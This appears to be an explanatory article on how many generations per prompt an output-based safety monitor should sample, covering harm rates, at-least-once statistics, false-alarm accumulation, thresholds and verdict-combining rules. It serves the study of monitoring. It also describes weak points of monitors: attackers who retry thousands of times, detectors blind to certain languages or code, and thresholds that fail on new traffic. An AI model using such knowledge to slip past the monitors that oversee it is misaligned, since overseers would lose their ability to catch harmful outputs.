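# How many generations per prompt an output-based safety monitor should sample: accuracy, cost and the choice of a budget

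## What output-based monitors do and why they sample more than once

An output-based monitor reads the text a language model has produced and decides from that text alone whether a response, or the prompt behind it, is unsafe. Developers run such monitors because safety training, which teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, makes harmful answers rarer but doesn't eliminate them. A monitor may read a single response to each prompt, or it may have the model answer the same prompt several times and read every answer. Each answer takes computing time and gives the monitor another chance to raise a false alarm, so developers have to decide how many to sample.

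Output-based monitors sample more than one response per prompt because models are inconsistent. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four fairly small open models, 20 times each. When one prompt asked for a passage of copyrighted text, the model refused 10 times, gave a hedged or partial answer 7 times and complied 3 times. Anyone who read only one response would probably have seen a refusal or a hedge and labeled the prompt safe. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the prompts drew more than one kind of response. Responses varied far more for copyright requests than for the rest, and hardly varied for the 15 prompts about self-harm, so inconsistency seems to be most common where the line between harmful and harmless is vague.

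A generation, or sample, is one complete response to one prompt. The sampling budget, k, is the number of generations a monitor draws per prompt. The harm rate, p, is the probability that a single generation for the prompt is harmful. The copyright prompt produced three compliances in 20 runs, so its p is around 0.15, but this estimate is rough because Larsen's runs covered four different decoding settings. If hedged answers also count as harmful, the estimate rises to 0.5. The judge is the rule, model or person that decides whether a generation is harmful, and its labels are treated as the truth in an experiment. Larsen used two language models as judges, and they agreed on 89.1% of the responses that both had labelled.

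### Why the same prompt gives different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, the software turns the scores into probabilities, and a random draw picks the next token. The model then repeats the step with that token added to the text. Temperature, written T, is the setting that controls how much the draws vary. If token i has score z_i, then

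probability of token i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives an example with four candidate tokens scored 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At a temperature of T = 1, the top token has a probability of 64% and the last one 2%. These become 87% and 0.1% at T = 0.5, and 45% and 8% at T = 2. Every token affects the ones after it, so one unlikely draw near the start can turn a refusal into an answer.

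Higher temperature made the models in Larsen's experiment less consistent. Across five runs at a fixed temperature, Llama 3.1 8B gave different kinds of response to 5.1% of prompts at T = 0 and 23.6% at T = 1. But outright compliance was rarest at T = 1, so a higher temperature does not necessarily make responses more dangerous on average. Larsen suggests this may be because the text became less coherent.

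At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the highest-scoring token each time, which is called greedy decoding. Identical prompts often still produce different outputs, even though greedy decoding involves no random draw. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from Thinking Machines Lab, describes 1,000 greedy completions of one harmless prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman, which came out in 80 different versions. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

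Rounding can make the same prompt produce different answers. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so (a + b) + c can differ in its last digits from a + (b + c). A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds numbers. As *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains, the tiny difference can change which token the model picks when two are nearly tied for first place. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server. The effect is erratic. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that one prompt's output in a batch of 8 first differed from its solo output at token 58, while its outputs in batches of 32 and 128 matched the solo output exactly.

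Engineers can remove most of this variation. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant operations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition. All 1,000 completions became identical, but serving was slower (42 seconds against 26 in a speed test). *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports near-zero variation with higher-precision arithmetic. Ordinary set-ups use neither method. In Larsen's greedy runs, Llama 3.1 8B gave five byte-identical responses for 73.4% of prompts, and Qwen 2.5 7B for only 17.6%. Most of the differences did not affect the label. It changed on 9.2% of the Qwen prompts, and some of those changes occurred because the judge gave identical text different labels.

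Even if greedy decoding were perfectly repeatable, it would be a poor guide to a model that users run at a higher temperature, because it shows only one of the model's possible answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found many prompts for which the greedy answer was safe but repeated sampling occasionally produced a harmful one.

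### What a monitor can read

A prompt filter is a safety system that reads the incoming request and can block it before the model generates any output. Such filters use little compute, but Luo and Gowda (2026) point out in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* that rewording a request can get it past them. This weakness matters most for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards and extract harmful content.

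Other monitors read the model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to each token. A small classifier on these numbers, called a probe, takes almost no compute to run. The probe in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) needs a single dot product per case. In arguing for a prompt filter instead, *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) points out that a probe fits only one model and cannot screen a request before that model starts processing it. A probe is also no use to someone who reaches a closed model through an API and never sees its activations.

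Output-based monitors need only text, so they suit closed models. The classifier inside the monitor, called the detector, is often a guard model, a separate language model fine-tuned to label text as safe or unsafe. Each generation it reads requires another pass through the guard model. How the text is presented also affects the guard model's accuracy. Sadhu and colleagues gave four guard models the same regulatory cases in the slot for the user's prompt and in the slot for the model's response, and all four distinguished violations from acceptable conduct better in the response slot.

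A monitor that reads only the output can miss harmful answers that look innocent without the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced separate prompt and output classifiers with an "exchange classifier" that reads the answer together with its prompt. Hired attackers then found serious vulnerabilities about half as often per query, and the classifier cost about 50% more to run. An exchange classifier is not strictly an output-based monitor, but the question of how many generations to feed it is the same. Anthropic's final system also adds probes, so the categories mix in practice.

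### What the extra generations are for

The simplest job for a monitor is to check the answer the user receives. One generation (k = 1) is enough for this, because whether that answer contains dangerous instructions does not depend on what other generations contain. The exchange classifier of Cunningham and colleagues works this way, reading the answer in small batches of tokens while the model is still writing it. When the detector is unsure about the answer, a monitor could use other generations as circumstantial evidence, but it would then be partly judging the prompt.

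Judging the prompt is a separate task, an audit of what the prompt can elicit. The audit estimates p, which requires generations the user never sees. Those unseen answers matter to an operator because the same user, or another, can send the prompt again. Angell and colleagues complain that most safety evaluations vary the prompts widely but draw only one or a few outputs from each. They calculate that a model handling a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, produces one harmful answer a day on average. The result of an audit is usually an at-least-once rate, the share of prompts with at least one harmful generation among k, and this rate can only rise as k grows.

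An audit must also combine the k verdicts into one. The ANY rule flags the prompt if the detector flags any of its k generations. The majority rule gives the prompt the label that most of its k generations receive. If the detector is perfect and only outright compliance counts as harmful, the ANY rule flags the earlier copyright prompt but the majority rule clears it. Luo and Gowda favour ANY because they think an audit should establish what a model can produce. However, under ANY, a single false alarm among the k generations is enough to flag a prompt.

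Operators can easily confuse an audit with a check of the delivered answer, and then they miscount the monitor's errors. Suppose the user received a refusal, but another answer sampled from the same prompt was harmful. A check of the delivered answer correctly passes it, and an audit under the ANY rule correctly flags the prompt. An operator who counts the flag as a false alarm, or the pass as a miss, is scoring one task by the standard of the other.

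Extra generations can also be used by a monitor that cannot recognise harm. A disagreement monitor measures how much the k generations differ, on the theory that wavering between refusal and compliance is a warning sign. It needs at least two generations. One such measure, semantic entropy, groups the answers by meaning and computes −Σ q_i log₂ q_i, where q_i is the share of answers in group i. If refusing, hedging and complying are the three meanings, the copyright prompt scores 1.44 bits, close to the maximum of 1.58 for three groups. A prompt scores zero whether the model refuses every time or answers harmfully every time, so the measure cannot tell these cases apart. Harmless prompts produce varied answers too, and the simplified inconsistency detector that Luo and Gowda tested caught more harmful cases than their word-based detector but raised many false alarms.

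### Measuring how well a detector works

A detector can miss harmful text and it can flag harmless text. Recall, written r, is the share of harmful generations that it flags. The false alarm rate, written f, is the share of harmless generations that it flags. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and it depends on a further number, the base rate b, which is the share of traffic that is in fact dangerous:

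precision = r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b))

In the table, an imaginary detector with r = 90% and f = 5% checks 10,000 generations from each of two prompts.

| | Half are harmful | 2% are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful and flagged | 4,500 | 180 |
| Harmful and missed | 500 | 20 |
| Harmless and flagged | 250 | 490 |
| Harmless and passed | 4,750 | 9,310 |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| False alarm rate | 5% | 5% |
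| Precision | 95% | 27% |

The detector is the same in both columns, but nearly three in four flags in the right-hand column are wrong. At a base rate of one in a thousand, precision would fall below 2%. The production system of Cunningham and colleagues flagged 0.05% of real traffic in total, so a false alarm rate of 5% would be far too high for that system.

Most detectors output a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which a generation is flagged. Lowering the threshold raises recall but also causes more false alarms. The ROC curve plots r against f over all thresholds, and the area under it, ROC-AUC, is the probability that a random harmful generation scores higher than a random harmless one. Random guessing gives an ROC-AUC of 0.5. The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall, and the area under it is PR-AUC. Random guessing gives a PR-AUC equal to the base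 rate (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015, *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*).

When harm is rare, ROC-AUC and PR-AUC can give very different impressions of the same detector. Luo and Gowda ran a detector based on word frequencies over the outputs of a Gemma model, about 2% of which were positive. Its ROC-AUC was 0.670, which seems mediocre but usable, while its PR-AUC was only 0.051. That is better than the 0.02 expected from guessing, but it means that, averaged over the levels of recall, about 19 flags in 20 were false. The run contained only four successful jailbreaks, so the exact values deserve little weight, but the arithmetic in the table would lead us to expect a gap between them.

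McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that PR-AUC is not always the better measure for rare events, contrary to a common view. ROC-AUC treats all false alarms alike, while PR-AUC gives most weight to those among the highest scores. The right weighting depends on how much harm each kind of error does. In most screening of live traffic, every flag blocks a user or takes up a reviewer's time, so mistakes at the top of the ranking do the most harm and PR-AUC is more informative. If a single miss would be a catastrophe and false alarms do little harm, the harmful cases with low scores matter more and PR-AUC emphasizes the wrong errors.

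Comparing PR-AUC across sampling budgets can also mislead, because the score can rise with the number of generations, k, even when the detector has not improved. If an experiment labels a prompt harmful when any of its k generations is harmful, a larger k tends to increase the number of prompts labeled harmful. This raises the base rate, and with it the PR-AUC expected from random guessing.

The judge's mistakes affect all of these measures. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* that a yes-or-no jailbreak judge flagged 61% to 70% of the responses to plain, harmless prompts, which contained no attack. An experiment that sends only harmful prompts would not have exposed this fault, so experiments also need harmless prompts to measure false alarm rates.

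## How the chance of seeing harm grows with each generation

Suppose for now that the judge and the detector make no mistakes. Whether an audit finds harm then depends only on the prompt's harm rate p, the number of generations k, and luck. A single generation is harmless with probability 1 − p. If each generation is a fresh draw and p stays fixed, all k are harmless with probability (1 − p)^k, so

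chance of at least one harmful generation = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For the copyright prompt in Larsen's experiment, with p around 0.15, this gives 15% with one generation, 39% with three and 80% with ten.

One more generation changes the outcome only if the first k were all harmless and the new one is harmful, so it adds p(1 − p)^k to the chance of seeing harm. At p = 0.2, the first generation adds 20 percentage points, the fourth adds 10 and the tenth adds less than 3. At p = 0.01, the first adds 1 point and the tenth still adds 0.9. The gain from each extra generation therefore shrinks quickly when harm is common, but starts small and shrinks very slowly when harm is rare.

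To have a 95% chance of seeing harm, an auditor needs k = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) generations, rounded up. For small p this is roughly 3/p.

| Harm rate p | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 | Generations for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 88% | 97% | 99.9% | ~100% | ~100% | 5 |
| 0.2 | 20% | 49% | 67% | 89% | ~100% | ~100% | 14 |
| 0.01 | 1% | 3% | 5% | 10% | 63% | ~100% | 299 |
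| 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 2,995 |

After k generations, one more raises the chance of seeing harm by p(1 − p)^k, where p is the prompt's harm rate. This gain is largest at p = 1/(k + 1), so the fourth generation adds most for prompts that produce harm one time in four, and the hundredth for prompts that produce it one time in a hundred. With a budget of k generations, the monitor will therefore mainly find prompts with harm rates of about 1/k or higher.

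### What a run of harmless generations shows

If all k generations are harmless, the usual upper limit on p is the highest value at which that would still happen 5% of the time, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/k). This limit is 63% for three generations, 45% for five, 26% for ten and 3% for a hundred, so three harmless generations don't rule out a prompt that gets a harmful answer more than half the time.

For large k the limit is close to 3/k, which statisticians call the rule of three. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same reasoning to whole benchmarks. A model that gives no harmful answer to the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, could still have a harm rate of 0.57%, or one in 174. These are 95% confidence limits. The probability that p lies below such a limit also depends on how common dangerous prompts are, so it need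 not be 95%.

The Clopper-Pearson interval is the standard exact method for putting limits on a proportion. If no generation is harmful, its lower limit is zero however many generations are sampled. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the lower limit is often zero in practice, because raising it above zero takes an exceedingly large number of generations when p is small.

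Another way to weigh a run of harmless generations is to calculate how far it should shift the odds between two candidate harm rates, such as 1% and 0.5%. Three harmless generations multiply the odds of the 1% rate by (0.99/0.995)³, or 0.985, which is almost no evidence. By Kaur's formula, halving the odds takes 138 harmless generations, or 1,386 if both rates are ten times lower.

If the judge labeled it correctly, a single harmful generation shows that the prompt can elicit harm, but it gives much less information about how often. In 520 trials, a harm rate of 1% would produce about five harmful outputs, so seeing exactly one is evidence for the lower rate of 0.5%.

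### The average harm rate and the at-least-once rate

For a set of harmful prompts in which prompt i has harm rate p_i, the average harm rate is the mean of the p_i. This is the share of answers that will be harmful if users send each prompt once, so an operator can use it to predict how many harmful answers a given volume of such traffic will produce. The at-least-once rate is the mean of 1 − (1 − p_i)^k, which is the share of prompts that will produce at least one harmful answer if each is sent k times.

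One generation per prompt is enough to estimate the average harm rate without bias, although a particular run may come out too high or too low. If a harmful generation scores 1 and a harmless one scores 0, the expected score for prompt i is p_i, so the expected share of harmful generations is the average of the p_i.

Extra generations reduce the noise in this estimate, but less than extra prompts do, because generations from one prompt share its harm rate and so partly repeat the same information. The standard correction divides the total number of generations by the design effect, 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of generations per prompt and ρ is the correlation between generations from the same prompt. For a fixed total, the estimate is most precise at k = 1, if the auditor has enough prompts.

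The at-least-once rate depends on k, and confusing it with the average harm rate can make published figures hard to interpret. Kaur gives an example from the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2. The company drew five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported four cases, or 1.2% of prompts, in which a response was more harmful than a fixed refusal. The card does not give the total number of harmful responses, so their share of all responses could be anywhere from 0.24%, if each of the four prompts produced one, to 1.2%, if each produced five.

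Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, sent 100 harmful prompts to two Llama 2 chat models under 49 decoding settings and drew 49 responses per prompt under each setting. The average harm rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of prompts with at least one harmful response in 49 climbed as the temperature rose. Many prompts had become less likely to produce harm, while others had moved from practically zero to slightly above it. These changes cancelled out in the average. However, when a prompt's chance of producing harm on each response rises from 0 to 0.02, its chance of producing at least one harmful response in 49 rises from 0 to 63%.

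The same paper criticizes an earlier comparison of two jailbreak methods, which reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The method that scored 89% had 392 responses per prompt in which to succeed, and the other had one. With 392 responses, a prompt with p = 0.01 produces at least one harmful response 98% of the time.

### Does single-output evaluation underestimate risk?

Luo and Gowda conclude that judging a model by one output per prompt "systematically underestimates" its vulnerability to jailbreaks. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, similarly criticize tests that allow only one or a few attempts. The claim of underestimation is wrong if vulnerability means the average harm rate, because one random generation per prompt estimates that rate without bias. It is true by definition if vulnerability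 means the at-least-once rate for some larger k, since that rate rises with k whenever any prompt has a harm rate strictly between 0 and 1. An experiment can usefully measure how steeply the at-least-once rate rises, but the rate cannot fall as k increases.

Feng and colleagues are still right that the average harm rate is the wrong measure of the risk from attackers who automate thousands of attempts and need only one to succeed. But the relevant k is the number of attempts the attacker can make, so an auditor who draws three generations also understates that risk, for the same reason as one who draws a single generation.

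Greedy decoding can bias even the average, because a greedy answer is not a random draw. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stochastic CHAOS* that deterministic runs hide rare dangerous outputs. But the bias can also be upward, since greedy runs of Larsen's models would have overstated their average compliance at a temperature of 1.

### Prompts with different harm rates

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^k applies to a single prompt. The curve for a set of prompts with different harm rates can have a quite different shape. In a set of 100 prompts, for example, 10 might have p = 0.5 and 90 might have p = 0.001. The second column of the table gives the number of these prompts expected to show harm at least once. The third gives the number expected if all 100 had the average harm rate, 0.0509.

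| Generations per prompt | Prompts showing harm | Same, using the average p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| 3 | 9.0 | 14.5 |
| 5 | 10.1 | 23.0 |
| 20 | 11.8 | 64.8 |
| 100 | 18.6 | 99.5 |
| 1,000 | 66.9 | 100 |
| 10,000 | ~100 | 100 |

The number of prompts with a harmful output nearly doubles from one generation to three, rises by about one from three to five, and barely changes from five to 20. The other 90 prompts can also elicit harm, and most of them will have done so by the thousandth generation, but an auditor who stopped at 20 would reasonably report that about 10 prompts are dangerous and that further sampling is a waste. A curve that flattens early shows that the audit has found most of the prompts whose harm rate is well above 1/k, but it shows almost nothing about prompts whose rate is far below that. This objection applies to Luo and Gowda's advice that about three generations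 capture most of the observable vulnerability. Angell and colleagues found prompts whose first harmful output appeared only after 10,000 or more samples.

Whether the 90 prompts matter depends on the purpose of the audit. If users send each prompt once, the 90 contribute only 0.09 of the 5.09 harmful answers expected, or less than 2%, so an operator concerned with total harm could ignore them. But an attacker who can retry thousands of times would find them nearly as useful as the other ten.

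The third column is wrong because (1 − p)^k is a convex function of p. By Jensen's inequality, the average of (1 − p)^k over prompts is at least as large as its value at the average p, so the shortcut overstates the at-least-once rate whenever harm rates vary between prompts. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) warn against this shortcut in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, and *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) makes the same point about repeated attempts at reasoning problems.

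Estimating each prompt's p separately and then applying the formula errs in the other direction. A prompt with p = 0.001 will usually show no harm in 10 generations, so its estimate is zero, and the formula then predicts that it will never show harm at any k. If an auditor has drawn b generations and s were harmful, there is an unbiased estimate for any k up to b:

1 − C(b − s, k) / C(b, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The estimate is the share of possible groups of k generations that contain at least one harmful generation. For the copyright prompt, with 3 compliances in 20 runs, the estimate is 40% at k = 3. For k above b, the estimate is undefined, and the auditor has to assume something about how harm rates vary.

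### The Beta model

A common assumption is that the harm rates follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with density proportional to p^(α−1) (1 − p)^(β−1). The average harm rate is α/(α + β). When α is below 1, the density piles up near zero, which suits a model that refuses most harmful prompts almost every time. Feng and colleagues average (1 − p)^k over this distribution to get the share of prompts that are still clean, meaning that none of their k generations was harmful:

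share still clean = Γ(α + β) Γ(β + k) / [Γ(β) Γ(α + β + k)]

The at-least-once rate is one minus this share. Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The same expression is easier to read as a product:

β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + k − 1)/(α + β + k − 1)

Each factor is the chance that the next generation is harmless, given that all earlier ones from the same prompt were. After j harmless generations, the prompt's expected harm rate falls from α/(α + β) to α/(α + β + j).

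With α = 0.4 and β = 4, values that Feng and colleagues use in a simulation, a prompt's expected harm rate is 9.1% before any sampling. It falls to 5.4% after three harmless generations and 0.4% after a hundred. The at-least-once rate, the chance of seeing at least one harmful output in k generations, is 9% at k = 1, 21% at 3, 29% at 5, 41% at 10, 74% at 100, 89% at 1,000 and 96% at 10,000. If every prompt had the same harm rate of 9.1%, the at-least-once rate would pass 99.9% by k = 100.

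For large k the share still clean is approximately

[Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × k^(−α)

This is a power law. With α = 0.4, each tenfold increase in k leaves about 40% of the prompts that had shown no harm still showing none, so seeing harm on 95% of prompts takes about 6,600 generations per prompt, and seeing it on 99% takes about 370,000. With a smaller α, reaching these targets takes more generations. Feng and colleagues say in passing that a small α makes risk grow rapidly, but their formula for the budget needed to reach a target has 1/α in the exponent, which implies the opposite.

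Each prompt's chance of staying clean shrinks exponentially, by a factor of 1 − p with every generation, but the total follows a power law because some prompts have very small p. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain this in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* As k grows, the prompts with higher harm rates drop out of the clean group, and those that remain are less and less likely to produce harm in the next generation. They prove that, under mild conditions, the share still clean shrinks like k^(−b) exactly when the density of harm rates near zero behaves like p^(b−1). For the Beta distribution, b is α. The theory also explains why Llama 3 8B was an exception to the power law in data on jailbreak attempts with 159 harmful prompts. The attack succeeded on every prompt within the sampling budget for that model, so there was no group of nearly safe prompts to slow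 the curve.

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, derive a more general result, in which the share of prompts still clean after k generations is proportional to e^(−μk) k^(−ν) for large k. If some prompts have harm rates arbitrarily close to zero, μ is zero and the share follows a power law. If every prompt has at least some minimum harm rate, μ is positive and the exponential term eventually dominates. The 100-prompt example belongs to the exponential case because no prompt has a harm rate below 0.001.

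The Beta model allows no such minimum. It also doesn't allow for a group of prompts with p exactly zero, so its at-least-once rate always approaches 100% as attempts increase. That assumption is questionable for ordinary traffic, where a request for a cake recipe, for example, will presumably never produce anything harmful. Feng and colleagues caution that α and β describe one set of harmful prompts with one attack, one model and one judge. Within those limits, the model can forecast the rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of under two percentage points.

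Small budgets provide little evidence about which tail is right. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, describe a curve made of two power laws. For example, if the share still clean is 0.9/k + 0.05/k^0.1, the first term is nearly seven times the second at k = 3, and a fit to such small budgets would mostly follow the first term. At k = 1,000, the first term gives only 0.09%, but the true share is 2.6%, almost all of it from the second term. Kazdan and colleagues therefore fit the distribution of harm rates to the raw counts rather than extend the curve directly. This makes better use of the data, but the forecast still depends on the assumed shape of the distribution near zero.

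### When k generations are worth fewer than k

All of these formulas assume that each generation is an independent draw with the same p. This fails for attackers who adapt each attempt to the previous response, and their k attempts may be more likely to produce harm than k independent ones. When a monitor resends an unchanged prompt, dependence between generations usually makes k of them less likely to show harm than k independent ones.

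Caching is the simplest case. Some servers store the answer to a prompt and return it when the same prompt arrives again. Ten requests then yield ten copies of one generation, and the chance of seeing harm stays at p. Servers also reuse stored computations on the text of the prompt, but this doesn't cause the same problem because they still sample each answer separately.

A fixed seed has the same effect as a stored answer. The seed is the random number generator's starting value, and it determines the whole sequence of draws. An auditor who sends the same seed every time gets the same text k times, apart from differences due to rounding. Repeated greedy decoding has nearly the same effect. It can be hard to tell from a paper whether a seed was reused in this way. Nguyen and colleagues list a seed of 0 among their settings for Llama 2, but the share of requests with at least one answer free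 of stock refusal phrases rose from 0% with one generation to 100% with a hundred, so the seed evidently did not make every answer the same.

If only d of the k generations are separate draws, the chance of seeing harm is 1 − (1 − p)^d. At p = 0.2, ten generations that include only three separate draws have a 49% chance of showing harm, compared with 89% for ten separate draws. Discarding duplicate texts is an unreliable way to find d, because a model may independently produce the same one-line refusal many times. It is safer to turn off stored answers, use a new seed for each request and record each seed.

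The harm rate p may also change during an audit. Joshi and colleagues note that providers sometimes replace the model behind an unchanged name. Generations drawn before the change are then poor evidence of the p that users face afterwards.

Detector errors can be correlated even when the generations are independent. Suppose the detector has a recall of r = 0.5 and p = 0.2. If it misses harmful generations at random, each generation has a chance rp = 0.1 of being both harmful and flagged, and 14 generations give a 77% chance of at least one correct flag. But a detector may flag every harmful answer to half of the prompts and none to the other half, perhaps because those answers use a language or code it cannot interpret. Its recall is still 0.5, but the chance of a correct flag for a randomly chosen prompt is now only 48% at k = 14, and it never exceeds 50% however many generations the auditor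 samples.

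## How false alarms accumulate and how verdicts are combined

An audit also goes wrong when the detector flags harmless text. If its mistakes are independent, they accumulate over k generations in the same way as harmful answers do, with the false alarm rate f in place of the harm rate p. Under the ANY rule, therefore,

chance of flagging a harmless prompt = 1 − (1 − f)^k

If each generation independently has a false-alarm rate f of 1%, the chance of at least one false alarm is 3.0% for three generations and 9.6% for ten. Nguyen and colleagues calculate 39.5% for 50. When fk is small, where k is the number of generations, the chance is close to fk, so it grows almost in proportion to k.

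A false alarm rate of 1% is lower than the best automatic judges achieve on difficult material. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges with human labels on two sets of responses to jailbreak attempts. The most accurate judge, JADES, breaks each harmful request into sub-questions and scores the response on each. It still wrongly flagged 5.8% of the failed attempts in one set and 3.9% in the other. Over ten generations, these rates would compound to a 45% and a 33% chance of at least one false alarm. A detector should make fewer mistakes on everyday chat, most of which is nothing like a jailbreak.

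False alarms can also accumulate within a single answer if a monitor checks it repeatedly. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, a 2026 paper on a fast guard model called ResponseGuard, describes a test in which the guard read answers one sentence at a time and stopped at the first alarm. It interrupted 95.0% of harmful answers, but also 28.5% of harmless ones.

### A million prompts a day

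The detector can flag a generation from a risky prompt in two ways. The generation may be harmful (probability p) and the detector may recognise it (probability r), or it may be harmless (probability 1 − p) and the detector may flag it by mistake (probability f). The flag rate per generation, q, is the sum of the two:

q = pr + (1 − p)f

Suppose an operator screens a million prompts a day. One in a thousand is risky, with a harm rate of p = 0.2, and the other 999,000 never elicit harm. The detector flags harmful outputs at a rate of r = 0.9 and harmless ones at a rate of f = 0.01, so it flags a single generation from a risky prompt with probability q = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.188. With k generations per prompt, the ANY rule flags a risky prompt with probability 1 − 0.812^k and a harmless one with probability 1 − 0.99^k.

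| Generations per prompt | Risky prompts caught, of 1,000 | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 188 | 9,990 | 1.8% |
| 3 | 465 | 29,671 | 1.5% |
| 10 | 875 | 95,522 | 0.9% |

Sampling ten generations per prompt instead of one catches nearly five times as many risky prompts but raises nearly ten times as many false alarms. New catches slow down because the detector has already flagged most of the risky prompts, while most of the harmless prompts are still unflagged and can trigger new false alarms. The first generation raises 53 false alarms for each risky prompt it catches. The tenth catches only 29 more risky prompts and adds 9,126 false alarms, or 316 for each catch. About 13 of the 875 catches occur only because the detector mistook a harmless answer for a harmful one.

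Programmers face a similar limit when they have a model write solutions until one passes a set of unit tests. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, show that if the tests sometimes pass a wrong solution, further attempts cannot make a passing solution more likely to be correct. They found that the best number of attempts was often below ten, because the harm from wrong solutions outweighed the benefit of more right ones. Similarly, in the screening example, about 1.8% of flagged generations are harmful at every k. Precision for prompts falls as k grows because several correct flags on one risky prompt count as a single catch.

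### Tightening the threshold

An operator who can handle only 10,000 false alarms a day can raise the detector's threshold as k grows. To keep a harmless prompt's chance of a flag at 1%, the operator needs

f = 1 − 0.99^(1/k)

The false-alarm rate per generation, f, is then 0.33% for three generations and 0.10% for ten. The stricter threshold also lowers recall, and how much depends on how well the detector's scores separate harmful from harmless text. Suppose the two sets of scores follow normal curves of equal width. A detector with 90% recall at f = 1% then has 81% at f = 0.33% and 70% at f = 0.10%. The ANY rule catches 188 risky prompts with one generation, 419 with three and 780 with ten, while false alarms stay at about 10,000. The stricter threshold therefore keeps most of the benefit of extra generations.

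In this example, three generations at the stricter threshold do worse than one at the original threshold only if recall falls below 32%, and ten do worse only if it falls below 10%. Recall can drop this far. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* also examines a guard model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. 99.8% of its scores are at zero or one, which leaves almost no room to adjust the threshold. When the false alarm rate had to stay at 1%, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall.

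A threshold that works on test data may also fail on new traffic. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, a November 2026 paper on guardrails that compare texts for similarity, describes a threshold that produced no alerts on 192 harmless replies from either of two models. On new kinds of harmless task, it flagged 7.8% of one model's replies and 36% of the other's. Compared with a lower threshold, it also cut correct detections for the first model from 11 of 19 to 1 of 19. Even if the tasks stay the same, 192 replies without an alert show only that f is below about 1.5%, with 95% confidence. To show that f is below 0.1%, an operator would need about 3,000 harmless generations without a flag.

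Even a modest shift between data sets can matter. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) reports that thresholds set to flag 1% of one pool of harmless user messages flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of another. If an output detector's false alarm rate rose by as much, a monitor sampling ten generations would flag between 18% and 31% of harmless prompts, compared with 9.6% at the intended rate. Published results can hide this problem. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), which compares detectors for malicious instructions hidden in an AI agent's inputs, sets each 1% threshold on the same harmless data it uses for evaluation. The paper acknowledges that this favours the detectors, because a real operator has to choose the threshold in advance.

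### Requiring more than one flag

Another way to limit false alarms is to flag a prompt only if the detector flags at least m of its k generations. The ANY rule is the case m = 1, the majority rule requires more than half, and the all-k rule requires m = k. If the verdicts are independent, the chance of flagging a risky prompt is

Σ C(k, j) q^j (1 − q)^(k−j), summed from j = m to j = k

For a harmless prompt, f replaces q. The table shows the results of applying these rules to the million prompts, with the detector at its original threshold. The last column gives the harm rate at which a prompt has a 50% chance of being flagged.

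| Rule | Risky prompts caught, of 1,000 | False alarms | Precision | Harm rate with an even chance of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single generation | 188 | 9,990 | 1.8% | 55% |
| ANY of 3 | 465 | 29,671 | 1.5% | 22% |
| Majority (2 of 3) | 93 | 298 | 24% | 55% |
| All 3 | 7 | 1 | 87% | 88% |
| ANY of 10 | 875 | 95,522 | 0.9% | 6% |
| 2 of 10 | 587 | 4,262 | 12% | 17% |
| 3 of 10 | 286 | 114 | 72% | 28% |
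| Majority (6 of 10) | 5 | under 1 | nearly 100% | 60% |
| All 10 | under 1 | under 1 | – | none |

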